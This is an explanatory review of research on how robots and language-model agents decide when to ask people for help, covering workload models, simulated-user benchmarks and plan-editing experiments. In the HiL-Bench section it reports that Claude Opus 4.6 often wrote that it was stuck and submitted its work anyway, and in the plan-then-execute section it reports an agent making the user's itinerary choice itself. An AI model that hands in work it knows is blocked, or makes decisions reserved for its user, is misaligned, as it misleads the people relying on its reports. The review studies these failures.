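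Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, address the gap between a correct plan and a completed task. Their system, R2-VLA, predicts how much the robot's next movement would differ from an expert's and requests the expert's movement if the difference exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the robot tries many candidates on complete held-out tasks and counts its failures, including physical ones. Among the thresholds with so few failures that luck is an unlikely explanation, R2-VLA picks the one that leads to the fewest requests.

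This test is strict. If the user allows a 20% failure rate and the robot tries ten thresholds on 100 tasks each, R2-VLA would accept only thresholds with ten or fewer failures to keep the chance of accepting any bad one below 10%. In simulation, the system raised average success by 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points over the same kind of robot that made no requests for help, and it met the user's target in most settings. As with KnowNo, the guarantee relies on the expert's help, and every request counts the same however busy the expert is.

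### Predicting the person's workload

Other researchers assign a penalty to each question. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), the penalty for interrupting is highest just after a question and falls steadily to a minimum. The robot asks when its uncertainty about the person's goal exceeds the penalty. With four possible goals, on a scale where 1 means they are all equally likely, the uncertainty is about 0.42 if one goal has a probability of 85% and the others 5% each. At a penalty of 0.8, the robot would ask only if the goals were equally likely, and at 0.3 it would ask in both cases. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) separates the burden of being notified from the burden of answering, so an agent that finds the answer itself and withdraws its question in time imposes only the first. It also adds a penalty for the time a task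 spends waiting.

These burden values are assumptions, whereas *To Ask or Not To Ask* (Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues, 2024) estimated its values from people's reports of their own workload. The robot in that study picks up food with a fork for people who can't feed themselves. It can hold the fork at three angles and turn it two ways, which gives six methods, and a banana slice needs a different method from a carrot. The robot learns from its successes and failures, but each failure may squash the food and annoy the person waiting for it. It can also ask the person which method to use.

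Banerjee and colleagues studied how burdensome a robot's questions are in an online experiment with 14 people with mobility limitations, three occupational therapists who restricted their own movement to imitate the effects of a stroke, and 89 people without limitations. During a session of about an hour and a half, a simulated robot sent them a question every one or two minutes while they added numbers, transcribed a video or did nothing else. Some questions were multiple-choice, such as naming a food. Others required people to draw a box around an item or explain in their own words why the robot had failed to pick it up. Each kind had easy and hard versions.

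After each question, people rated their workload on scales adapted from the NASA-TLX. The score ran from 0 to 1 and was weighted 0.4 for mental demand, 0.4 for effort and 0.2 for time pressure. It averaged 0.40 for the people with limitations and the therapists, and 0.36 for the others. The difference is statistically significant but small compared with the standard deviation within each group, which was almost 0.3.

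Banerjee and colleagues used these ratings to fit a formula:

predicted workload = γ × starting workload + contributions of recent questions + constant.

A question's contribution depends on its type, its difficulty, what else the person was doing and how long ago it came. For people without limitations, the prediction's typical error was about 0.24, compared with 0.31 for a fixed guess. Looking further back didn't make it more accurate. The version used for people without limitations in the later test covers only the last 50 seconds, and the version for people with limitations only the current ten-second step, so neither can represent someone who gets steadily more tired of questions over a meal.

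The decision rule, LinUCB-QG, compares the predicted workload with how wrong the robot's choice could be. For each way of using the fork, the robot has an estimated chance of success and a margin of error. It subtracts the most pessimistic estimate for its first choice from the most optimistic estimate for its second. The robot asks a question if this gap exceeds the predicted workload multiplied by a weight w.

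Suppose the robot estimates 0.6 ± 0.2 for its first choice with a banana and 0.5 ± 0.3 for its second. The gap is the second choice's upper bound minus the first's lower bound, or 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. With w = 1, the robot asks if the predicted workload is 0.3 but not if it is 0.5. For a piece of melon with estimates of 0.9 ± 0.05 and 0.7 ± 0.05, the gap is −0.1, so the robot never asks. The gap is a worst case and usually overstates the value of an answer, though the weight w can partly offset this.

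In simulation, with success given somewhat more weight than workload, the robot asked questions about 87% of foods when it used ratings from people without limitations, but only 33% when it used ratings from people with limitations and therapists. Its success rate per attempt fell from 67% with the first set of ratings to 34% with the second, barely above the 29% of a robot that never asked. The people who found questions more burdensome were therefore asked far fewer, but their robot succeeded much less often. Banerjee and colleagues also combined success and workload into one score, using eight different weightings. With the ratings from people with limitations and therapists, either always asking or never asking scored higher than LinUCB-QG at every weighting, though often by less than the margin of uncertainty.

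The results were better with a real robot. Nineteen people, one of whom had multiple sclerosis, tried three methods with plates of banana, carrot and melon. LinUCB-QG had 26% higher success than the robot that never asked and slightly lower success than the robot that always asked, but it increased workload by 47% less than always asking did. It mostly asked about the banana and picked up the other foods by itself.

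This test shows that a robot can save effort by asking selectively, but it is weaker evidence for the value of predicting workload. The participants had nothing else to do, and the robot's predictions assumed an easy multiple-choice question with no distraction, so it couldn't hold back a question because someone was busy. The participant with multiple sclerosis reported low workload with all three methods, possibly because answering was simple and this person was used to asking for help every day.

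Fewer or better-chosen requests don't always increase trust. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), robots that learned when to alert a supervisor reduced the workload of a small group of mostly inexperienced people. But they trusted alerts triggered by a fixed threshold slightly more, probably because those alerts followed visible signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping.

### Kinds of question

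The burden also depends on what the robot asks for. *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) distinguishes three types of robot query. In a label query, the robot makes a movement and asks whether it was right. In a demonstration query, it asks the person to show it what to do in a particular situation. In a feature query, it asks whether some aspect of the task matters, for example "Can I pour salt from any height?" One answer to that question covers every height, rather than just the one the robot would try in a label query.

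People seem to prefer feature queries when they are learning. Cakmak had volunteers play a robot learning a task from a human instructor, and about 82% of their questions were feature queries, according to Neuroscience News' *Teach Your Robot Well*. Other volunteers then taught a real robot, and Georgia Tech reports that 72% of them called feature queries the smartest. But feature queries can still be hard to answer, because someone who has poured salt for years may never have thought about the height and could judge a single pour more easily than state a rule.

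### During the task or afterwards

Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, compared robots that asked a question at every turn, only under certain conditions, or only when the teacher invited one. According to *Active Learning with Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration*, constant questions made the interaction unpleasant, and the researchers proposed letting the teacher decide when the robot could ask. This gives people control but requires them to work out when the robot needs to know something.

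In *EgoAsk*, Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) measured this burden separately from the burden of interruption. The EgoAsk system uses smart glasses to share a person's view with a household robot. It identifies an object the person is handling and lists the information the robot would need to help with it later. It then removes what it already has and scores each remaining item from 0 to 2 for relevance to the current activity and for usefulness. The robot asks about the item with the highest product of the two scores. For instance, if someone is drinking from a cup, it may ask "What do you usually drink from this cup?"

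Eighteen people aged 19 to 33 tidied household objects in a laboratory furnished as a home. Each did three rounds with five objects, in a balanced order. In one round, they decided for themselves what to tell the robot. In another, the robot asked questions while they tidied, and in the third, it asked them afterwards, away from the table. The robot sought the same information in both rounds with questions, asking up to three per object. The results table gives average burden ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 is the most burdensome.

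| Burden | User-led teaching | Questions during the task | Questions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing what the robot lacks | 4.67 | 2.72 | 2.87 |
| Recalling the context | 3.94 | 3.56 | 5.33 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 3.20 | 2.28 |
| Overall workload (NASA-TLX) | 3.13 | 3.09 | 3.01 |

The results clearly supported the first hypothesis, that questions from the robot would make it easier to notice what it lacked. One participant said they would never have thought to explain what different cups were for. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) notes that recent robot research has often tried to minimise interaction with the user. But participants found user-led teaching, in which the robot asked no questions, the most demanding way to work out what the robot needed.

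Hu and colleagues also expected that questions during the task would require less recall than questions afterwards. The ratings support this, but only on one questionnaire item. They had planned to combine three items, but the answers were too weakly related to form a single measure. In the interviews, people said it was easy to talk about something they were holding. One person who was questioned afterwards went back to the table to look at an object before answering.

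The evidence was weakest for the third hypothesis, that questions during the task would interrupt people more. The direct comparison between questions during and after the task just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046), but the test across all three rounds did not (p = 0.096). Slow software may have caused some of the interruption. One participant had already moved on to other objects while the robot was still asking about the first.

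Overall workload hardly differed between the rounds. Eleven people liked questions during the task best, five preferred questions afterwards, and two preferred to lead the teaching themselves. Some who preferred questions during the task said they had to pause, but thought this was better than having to remember things later. Others wanted to finish tidying first and then answer in comfort.

Earlier interruption experiments suggest a compromise that Hu and colleagues didn't test. The robot could ask after the person puts one object down and before they pick up the next, when they would be between steps but could still remember what they had just done. The round with questions afterwards combined a delay, a batch of questions and a move away from the table, so the study can't show which of these made recall harder.

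The objects also belonged to the laboratory, and participants only imagined owning them. Recalling an imagined habit may be harder than describing a real one. Hu and colleagues didn't check whether the answers were accurate or complete either, so it is unclear whether the answers that took less effort were also better.

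## Benchmarks with simulated users

Hu and colleagues needed 18 people to compare three ways of teaching one robot. Comparing dozens of language-model agents, or training one, takes far more conversations than researchers could ask people to hold, so they often use simulated users instead. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained an assistant to ask about the picture a user wants before an image generator draws it. A training run could take nearly 77,000 conversations (256 for each of up to 300 steps), compared with the 456 collected in their study with real people.

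A simulated user also makes results easier to check, because researchers know its exact preferences and can give every agent the same information.

### How researchers build one

These benchmarks usually start with a complete request and hide part of it. Pranav M R and colleagues took detailed descriptions of photographs and used a language model to split each one into separate details, such as the colour of a car. They removed between one and 15 of these details and had a model rewrite the rest as a natural request. Another model, which could read the full description, simulated the user and was instructed to answer only what the assistant asked. After its questions, the assistant wrote out its best guess at what the user wanted, and a further model counted how many of the missing details the assistant had recovered.

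These instructions affect what an agent learns. The simulated user in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) was cooperative and revealed its goal gradually. It treated vague questions such as "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" as a cue to reveal the next part, so the agent soon learned to keep repeating them. The researchers had to switch to a stricter simulated user for training. A real person might find such a question hard to answer because they would have to work out what information the agent is missing. People teaching Hu and colleagues' robot had the same difficulty when it asked no questions.

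Most simulated users answer for as long as the agent keeps asking. Pranav M R and colleagues also built an impatient one, which stops after a random number of answers. If the agent may ask at most B questions, the probability that this user answers no more than b of them is (b/B)^1.5. With ten questions allowed, the user stops after five or fewer about 35% of the time and answers about two thirds of the questions on average. The user becomes more likely to stop as the conversation goes on, but the simulation doesn't make later answers less accurate.

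### HiL-Bench: gaps that appear during the work

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice gaps in a request that become visible only after the work has started. It uses 150 programming tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of changes to real software projects, and 150 from BIRD, in which the agent answers a question by writing an SQL database query. In each task, annotators planted three to five "blockers", which are gaps or conflicts that prevent a correct solution. Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% are missing facts, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. For instance, one question asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without giving a time limit, and another asks about schools in northern California but names schools in the south.

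An agent often can't detect a blocker from the request alone. It may have to open the database and find seven similar rating columns before it can tell that "overall rating" could mean any of them. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the SQL tasks without access to the databases, the share of blockers it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. An agent that asks all its questions before it begins would therefore miss most of these blockers, which limits what co-planning before execution can achieve.

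The agent asks for help through a command called ask_human. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, compares the question with a list of the task's blockers. If the question targets one of them, the agent receives the exact missing information. Otherwise it receives only the words "irrelevant question".

Trinh and colleagues score the questions with Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, like the F1 score for specifications. Recall is the share of blockers that the agent resolved by asking, and precision is the share of its questions that targeted a blocker. Suppose a task has five blockers and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is only 8% (4/50), so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. If it resolved the same four with eight questions, its Ask-F1 would be about 62%.

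The table gives results for four models from early 2026. The pass rates are pass@3, the share of tasks the agent solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Task and model | Passed with all information | Passed with option to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL: GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| SQL: GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
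| SQL: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| SQL: Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Programming: GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Programming: GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Programming: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Programming: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

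All four models could do most of the tasks when they had the information, but they rarely obtained it by asking. Part of the drop occurs because an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass. An agent with a 61% chance of resolving each of four blockers would resolve all four 14% of the time, and at least once in three independent attempts about 36% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 had a recall of about 61% on the SQL tasks and passed 39% of them.

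The two GPT models seldom noticed that information was missing, so having someone to ask made little difference to them. Gemini asked about many more of the gaps in the SQL tasks, but its questions were often too broad to target a specific one. In 45% of the Claude Opus 4.6 failures that Trinh and colleagues classed under "alignment", the model wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway. Decision theory assumes that an agent with a good estimate of its chances will act on that estimate, which Claude did not do in these cases.

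The difference between the two pass rates doesn't show how often real tasks need a question. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if models that couldn't ask passed it at most 5% of the time, so an agent that asked nothing would rarely pass. If only one real request in ten lacked necessary information, an agent that passed 90% of the complete requests and none of the others would still pass 81% overall. Every task in the benchmark also has at least three blockers, so the pass rates can't show whether an agent would avoid asking unnecessary questions when a request is complete.

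Trinh and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask questions. It earned 0.3 for each question that targeted a blocker, lost 0.1 for each one that was irrelevant or repeated, and at the end earned the share of the blockers it had found, from 0 to 1. With four blockers, finding one more is worth 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, so asking a question raises the expected reward if the chance of hitting a new blocker is more than about 15%. Although this scheme penalized wasted questions only lightly, precision, recall and the pass rate all improved on tasks the model hadn't seen. Training on SQL tasks also improved its questions in programming tasks and vice versa, though by less, which suggests that it learned something general about noticing gaps.

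Newer models do much better. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the benchmark's public ranking, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. These scores appear to be pass@3 across both kinds of task, with the option to ask. The best models now do about as well by asking as the four earlier models in the table did when they were given all the information, which was 77% to 87% on average.

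Some of the rise may come from a change in the testing. GPT-5.4 scores 9.7% in the ranking, close to its average in the table, but Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3% in the ranking and averages 24% in the table. Pass rates also don't measure how many questions the agent asked, so the newer models may be asking better questions or just more of them.

### ReSHAPE: preferences the user can't state in advance

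Each blocker in HiL-Bench has one exact answer, and the simulated person always knows it. Preferences are often less definite. The Savannah traveller would have accepted more cuisines in return for cheaper meals, and someone who asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8 may be happy with a cheap one rated 3.3. Travellers leave these trade-offs out of their requests because they don't yet know what is available. Zhang and colleagues therefore let agents write exceptions into the specification, such as lowering the minimum rating from 3.8 to 3.3 where the average meal costs less than $30.

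They adapted existing travel and shopping tasks to test whether agents find such exceptions. For each task, their software looked for a trade-off that the available options allowed, then created a simulated user who would accept it but didn't mention it in the request. The user's hidden preferences give every possible plan a score, in which a strength such as cheap meals can make up for a weakness such as a low rating. The user accepts a plan if it scores no more than 0.05 below the best plan that fits the original request. One condition in the request must be met whatever the plan's other strengths, and the agent isn't told which one.

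The agent can receive at most ten responses from the user, counting both answers to questions and reactions to plans. The hidden preferences determine each response, and a language model puts it into ordinary words without giving any numbers or thresholds.

Twenty people helped check whether the simulated user's choices were realistic. In each of six cases, they read about a traveller and chose between a plan that met the original request and one that met only a revised one. The revision was either the planted trade-off or a decoy that made up for the weakness with something the traveller didn't care about. Most participants agreed with the simulated user in 11 of the 12 scenarios, and they split evenly in the other. Individual choices matched the simulated user's 76% of the time (95% interval 66% to 85%), which is about as often as possible given how much the participants disagreed with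 one another.

Zhang and colleagues found that adding one correct trade-off to the specification made planners much more likely to find an acceptable plan. In the travel tasks, the success rate rose from 12% to 55% with Gemini 3.6 Flash as the planner and from 14% to 47% with GPT-6 Luna. In the shopping tasks, it rose from 26% to 38% with Gemini and from 22% to 57% with GPT-6 Luna. As with HiL-Bench, the researchers kept only tasks where the missing information mattered, so these gains are weak evidence of how much a trade-off would help with the average request.

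Agents left to revise the specification themselves rarely found the trade-off. In the travel tasks, the best of 14 agent systems produced specifications that allowed 32% of the acceptable plans, weighted by how strongly the user felt about each. Specifications with the correct trade-off added allowed 54%. In the shopping tasks, the figures were 13% for the best of eight systems and 53% with the correct trade-off added. Three quarters of the agents' actions in the travel tasks were either asking the user about preferences or checking plans without the user. Only about a tenth showed the user a plan.

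Zhang and colleagues then limited Gemini 3.6 Flash to one strategy at a time. The table gives averages over 88 travel tasks, so F1 can't be calculated directly from the precision and recall beside it.

| Strategy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accepted plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about preferences | 14.7% | 9.6% | 5.3% | 22% |
| Check plans without the user | 6.9% | 22.9% | 3.5% | 19% |
| Show one plan outside the specification at a time | 14.2% | 43.6% | 15.0% | 35% |
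| Show pairs of plans to test a trade-off | 14.6% | 28.6% | 12.3% | 26% |
| Original specification | 12.5% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 12% |
| Correct trade-off added | 26.5% | 53.8% | 21.5% | 55% |

Zhang and colleagues found that showing single plans raised F1 by 9.7 points compared with asking about preferences (95% interval 5.0 to 15.0). With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the advantage was 11.2 points. But Gemini did just as well on accepted plans when it was free to mix strategies, with rates of 31% to 36%. Showing plans is clearly better than only asking, but the study didn't find that it beats a mixture of the two.

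Most of the benefit came from about the first four responses. After that, the specifications allowed a larger number of acceptable plans, but the planner didn't find one any more often. It delivers only one plan, so once it has enough good ones to choose from, excluding bad plans matters more than adding good ones. The later responses would only have added to a real user's burden. The worked example of the tiring user also peaked after four questions, but that user's answers were getting worse, while the simulated user's answers stayed equally reliable.

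The comparison may favour showing plans over asking questions. Reading a three-day itinerary takes longer than answering a short question, yet each uses one unit of the budget. The rule against numbers also makes questions less useful, because a real traveller might be able to say that a rating of 3.3 is fine below $30. Zhang and colleagues argue that people usually can't say this until they see the options. Their 20-person study doesn't test that claim, because the participants chose between plans and answered no questions about preferences.

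### Magentic-UI: help with the plan and during the work

Before Magentic-UI drafts its editable plan, the lead agent judges whether the request is clear and asks a question if it isn't. The user can edit the plan, comment on it in a message, or ask for a new one. Nothing runs until the user accepts a plan. If the plan stops working during execution, the agent writes a new one and asks for approval again. The user can save a plan that worked and reuse it for similar tasks, so co-planning once may help with several tasks.

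Mozannar and colleagues tested the system on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions can require web browsing, reading files and running code. The agents used GPT-4o, a fairly weak model by current standards. A simulated user commented on the plans, helped when the agents asked, and supplied an answer if they ended without one. One version of the simulated user was o4-mini, a stronger model, and the other was GPT-4o with a human-written solution to each question.

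| Arrangement | Correct answers | Tasks in which the agents asked for help | Requests per task with any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents alone | 30.3% | none | none |
| Stronger model as user | 42.6% | 4.3% | 1.7 |
| User with a written solution | 51.9% | 10% | 1.1 |

Besides responding to the few requests for help, the user with the written solution gave the final answer in 18% of the tasks, or about 29 of the 162. The total gain over the agents alone was about 35 tasks, so the user may have solved many of those without the agents. The written solutions often contained the correct answer. Mozannar and colleagues told the simulated user to guide the agents without revealing it, but the user still revealed it in 6% of the tasks in which the agents produced a final answer.

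The experiment therefore can't separate the value of co-planning from the value of help during the work or an answer at the end. Mozannar and colleagues regard the gain as a lower bound on the value of human input, since real users can step in at any time. This seems optimistic for the version with written solutions, because people who delegate a question usually don't already have a solution. The count of requests also excludes the work of reading and correcting every plan.

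### Training agents to limit the user's effort

None of these tests distinguishes an easy question from a hard one. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, made that distinction part of an agent's training. The agent receives a vague version of a request, while the simulated user can read the precise one and sorts each question by the effort it requires:

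- Low effort means that the precise request contains the answer.
- Medium effort means that it doesn't, so the user thinks about the question and then has to refuse, for example by replying "I don't know".
- High effort means that the user would have to do extra work, such as reading the program's code.

The agent earns a reward for the task and for following the user's preferences about how to communicate. It loses 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one, and gains 0.05 if all its questions are low-effort. The training method keeps the total between 0 and 1, so a single high-effort question can cancel half the reward for a perfect result. The limit also weakens the penalty when the agent fails a task completely, because the reward is already close to zero.

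Sun and colleagues trained a model with 36 billion parameters to find the functions in a program that needed changing and to research difficult questions. A session counts as low-effort if none of the agent's questions required more than low effort from the user. If the agent gave a wrong solution without asking anything, the session counts as high-effort, because the user would have to find and correct the mistake.

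| Training | Functions: task score | Functions: low-effort sessions | Research: correct answers | Research: low-effort sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 43.7% | 18.2% | 37.6% |
| Without rewards for effort | 53.4 | 37.8% | 23.0% | 44.8% |
| With rewards for effort | 56.3 | 75.6% | 26.6% | 47.7% |

In the programming task, the rewards for low user effort doubled the share of low-effort sessions and didn't reduce the quality of the work. Without these rewards, the agent learned to ask the user more and more questions that were difficult or impossible to answer. The rewards reduced the burden on users much less in the research task.

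The trained agent also learned when a question was unnecessary. It asked at least one question in every vague programming task, up from half before training, but seldom asked when the request was precise. Its success rate at fixing the program rose from 29% to about 36% with vague requests. With precise requests it fell slightly, from 55.8% to about 53%, so the training may slightly reduce success where the agent has no reason to ask.

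Pranav M R and colleagues took a simpler approach and limited the number of questions. The assistant could ask one question for each missing detail, and its reward was the share of those details it recovered. Training raised this share from 27.7% to 78.2% with a patient simulated user. When the assistant couldn't ask anything, the share was about 14% both before and after training, so the improvement came from better questions, not better guesses. But when the assistant could decide when to stop, it usually asked too few questions and recovered a share 7 to 13 percentage points lower.

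Training the assistant with impatient users didn't help, although this was expected to teach it to ask the most valuable questions first. When the simulated user could stop at any time, the assistant trained with impatient users recovered 65.9% of the details, compared with 69.1% for the one trained with patient users.

### How simulated users differ from people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between simulated users and people. In the study, 451 people and 31 simulated users worked through the same 165 tasks with the same agent. The tasks came from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer-service requests for an airline and a shop, normally from simulated customers. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people, but its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose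 models that simulated users, reaching up to 77.8%.

Zhou and colleagues describe testing with simulated customers as an "easy mode" for agents. The simulated customers tended to give names, order numbers and dates all at once, while real people often left the agent to ask for them. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. People also complained when something went wrong, while simulated customers more often politely changed their approach. More capable models did not necessarily simulate customers more realistically. In a small test, telling a model to behave more like the people in the study made some of its habits more realistic but made it less like them overall.

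The people were acting out written instructions, so real customers may differ even more from the simulated ones. τ-bench's automatic scoring was also unreliable. The people considered their request successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures, and judged a third of those it marked as successes to be partial or complete failures.

A benchmark can also make an agent look worse than it is. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran the shop tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Tests with simulated users overestimated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated it on the hardest ones. Changing only the model that simulated the user changed the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. The simulation was least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular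 English, so an average success rate can hide how well an agent serves particular groups.

This could affect HiL-Bench in either direction. Its simulated person is stricter than most colleagues, who would try to make sense of a broad question and might mention something the agent hadn't asked about. But it never misreads a question or gives a wrong answer. If a real colleague answered correctly 90% of the time, an agent that asked about all four blockers in a task would get four correct answers only 66% of the time.

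The estimates of burden are weaker still. HiL-Bench and ReSHAPE count every question equally, so neither can show whether ten easy questions are better than three hard ones. Sun and colleagues grade the effort of answering by whether a hidden text contains the answer, but a person who wrote a vague request may not have those details in mind. When 33 people with programming experience tried the trained agent, it asked them more high-effort questions than the untrained one did, which Sun and colleagues attribute partly to the simulated user's poor estimates of effort.

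Real people also decide when to stop differently from simulated users. The simulated impatient user of Pranav M R and colleagues stops at random, however useful the questions are. In their study with 76 people, participants answered an average of 2.8 questions from the trained assistant and 4.9 from the untrained one, yet got pictures closer to what they wanted with the trained assistant. The researchers suspect that people stop once they feel they have said enough. Each question and answer was longer with the trained assistant, so the question counts overstate the reduction in effort, though its sessions were still about 18% shorter. Participants described a picture that stayed on the screen, which is easier than working out preferences for a trip.

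None of the simulated users in these benchmarks become less accurate as they answer more questions, so an agent that does well with them may ask more than a tired person can usefully answer. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare many agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

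## Experiments in which people plan with language-model agents

People who review a plan can delete a step it needs or approve one that won't work, but researchers seldom build such mistakes into simulated users. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) measured how real people improve or damage an agent's plans. They gave 248 people six everyday tasks, such as paying off a credit card, and varied whether each person could edit the plan, correct the agent as it carried out the plan, do both, or neither. Smaller experiments have since tested clarifying questions, finer editing tools and plans that people can revise halfway through.

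### Editing the plan and correcting its execution

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a weak model by current standards, and worked in a simulation, so no real money moved. It first wrote a plan in numbered steps, then turned each main step into one action, such as a bank transfer, and took the actions in order.

He and colleagues divided people into four groups of 60 to 64. Two groups could edit the agent's plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps, and the other two had to accept its first plan. In one group of each pair, the agent showed people every action before taking it, and they could approve it, comment so that the agent tried again, or enter a different action by hand. This two-by-two design separates the effect of editing the plan from the effect of stepping in during execution.

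Three of the original plans had a fault and three had none. The researchers rated every plan from 1 to 5, where 5 meant the plan covered the whole request in all the necessary detail. They also measured execution accuracy, the share of tasks that ended with the correct result. The table gives two ratings after editing, the first for people who could only edit the plan and the second for people who could also correct its execution.

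| Task | Fault in the original plan | Rating before editing | Ratings after editing | Correct: no involvement | Correct: execution only | Correct: planning only | Correct: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Currency exchange | Two transactions in one step | 2.0 | 2.3, 2.4 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| 2. Credit card payment | No search for the full card number | 3.0 | 2.9, 2.9 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
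| 3. Television repair | Unnecessary last step | 3.0 | 2.7, 2.9 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| 4. Alarms | None | 5.0 | 4.3, 4.8 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| 5. Return flight | None | 5.0 | 4.6, 4.8 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| 6. Trip to Japan | None | 5.0 | 4.7, 4.6 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 3.8 | 3.6, 3.7 | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

People who were involved at both stages got 56% of the tasks right, while the agent alone got 54%. People who could edit the plan but not correct what the agent did with it scored lowest, at 47%. Neither kind of involvement had a statistically significant effect on average accuracy, but the effects went in opposite directions in different tasks.

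### A repaired plan, a damaged plan and a late correction

In task 1, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The agent put both transactions in one step, but it took only one action per step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. Splitting the step in two solved the problem, but few of the people who could edit the plan did this. The average plan rating was 2.3, as it would be if a tenth of them had raised the plan from 2 to 5 and the rest had left it alone. In that group, 10% of the tasks ended correctly. People who could step in only during execution never succeeded, because they could change an action but not add a step.

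Task 4 was to set an alarm for 7:30 every weekday morning, then cancel Thursday's and replace it with one at 8:00 p.m. The agent's plan was correct, and without help the agent succeeded 95% of the time. When people could edit the plan but not correct the execution, the success rate fell to 75%. When they could do both, it was 82%, possibly because some people later fixed the errors their edits had introduced. The editing tool, rather than bad judgment, may have caused some of the harm. Deleting a step also deleted everything listed under it, and people used the delete button 394 times across the six tasks. Some of them asked for a way to undo mistakes.

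In task 6, the plan for a week in Japan was sound and included a step in which the user would choose between itineraries. When the agent executed the plan automatically, it made this choice itself and usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Stepping in at this point raised the success rate from 6% to 23%. Most people still missed the error, perhaps because they had to compare the itinerary with a request that contained 11 details.

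The lower ratings in tasks 4, 5 and 6 are partly a result of the rating scale. Editing can't raise the rating of a plan that already has the top score, so a few careless edits are enough to lower the average. A plan rated 2 can fall by only one point but rise by three. The ratings therefore show that some people damaged good plans, but they exaggerate the contrast with task 1. The drop of 20 percentage points in execution accuracy is stronger evidence of harm in task 4, although a success rate of 95% also left little room for improvement.

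Two choices in the analysis make people look somewhat better than they were. To isolate the effect of stepping in during execution, He and colleagues left out the tasks in which editing had made the plan worse. This also raised the average accuracy of people involved at both stages from 56% to 58%. They also excluded anyone who failed an attention check and four people who produced more than three low-quality plans. The results therefore describe fairly attentive people, and ordinary users may pay less attention.

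### Why involvement didn't improve calibrated trust

Someone who has worked through a plan might be expected to know whether it is any good. To test this, the researchers asked each person whether they trusted that executing the plan could produce a correct outcome, and compared the answer with the plan's rating. The formula for calibrated trust in the plan is

CTₚ = 1(trust = yes, rating = 5) + 1(trust = no, rating < 5).

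Each term equals 1 if both conditions in its brackets hold and 0 if they don't. A person scores 1 for trusting a top-rated plan or distrusting any other plan, and 0 otherwise. Calibrated trust in the execution, CTₑ, is scored the same way, but based on whether the result is correct instead of on the plan's rating.

Average calibrated trust in the plan was 0.50 or 0.51 in all four groups. Half of the original plans were faulty, so a person who trusted every plan would also have scored 0.5, and most people trusted nearly all of them. Judging by their scores, people in the two groups that couldn't edit trusted 87% of the faulty plans and the same share of the good ones. Editing had a significant effect only in task 4, the alarm task, where it made calibrated trust worse. The groups that couldn't edit the plan scored 0.94 and 0.97, compared with 0.80 and 0.90 for those that could, probably because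 some people damaged the plan and still trusted it.

He and colleagues think the plans misled people because they looked plausible. The steps were in a clear order and covered most of the request, even when the plan contained an error. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)." The fault in task 1 was especially hard to see, because the text mentioned both transactions. The tutorial had explained that each main step would become one action, but the editing screen didn't show what that action would be. The researchers suggest showing the action next to the step.

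People also got little useful feedback while they could still change the plan, because they had to judge it before they saw any of it run and couldn't return to it afterwards. The same participant would have preferred to plan, test the result and then plan again.

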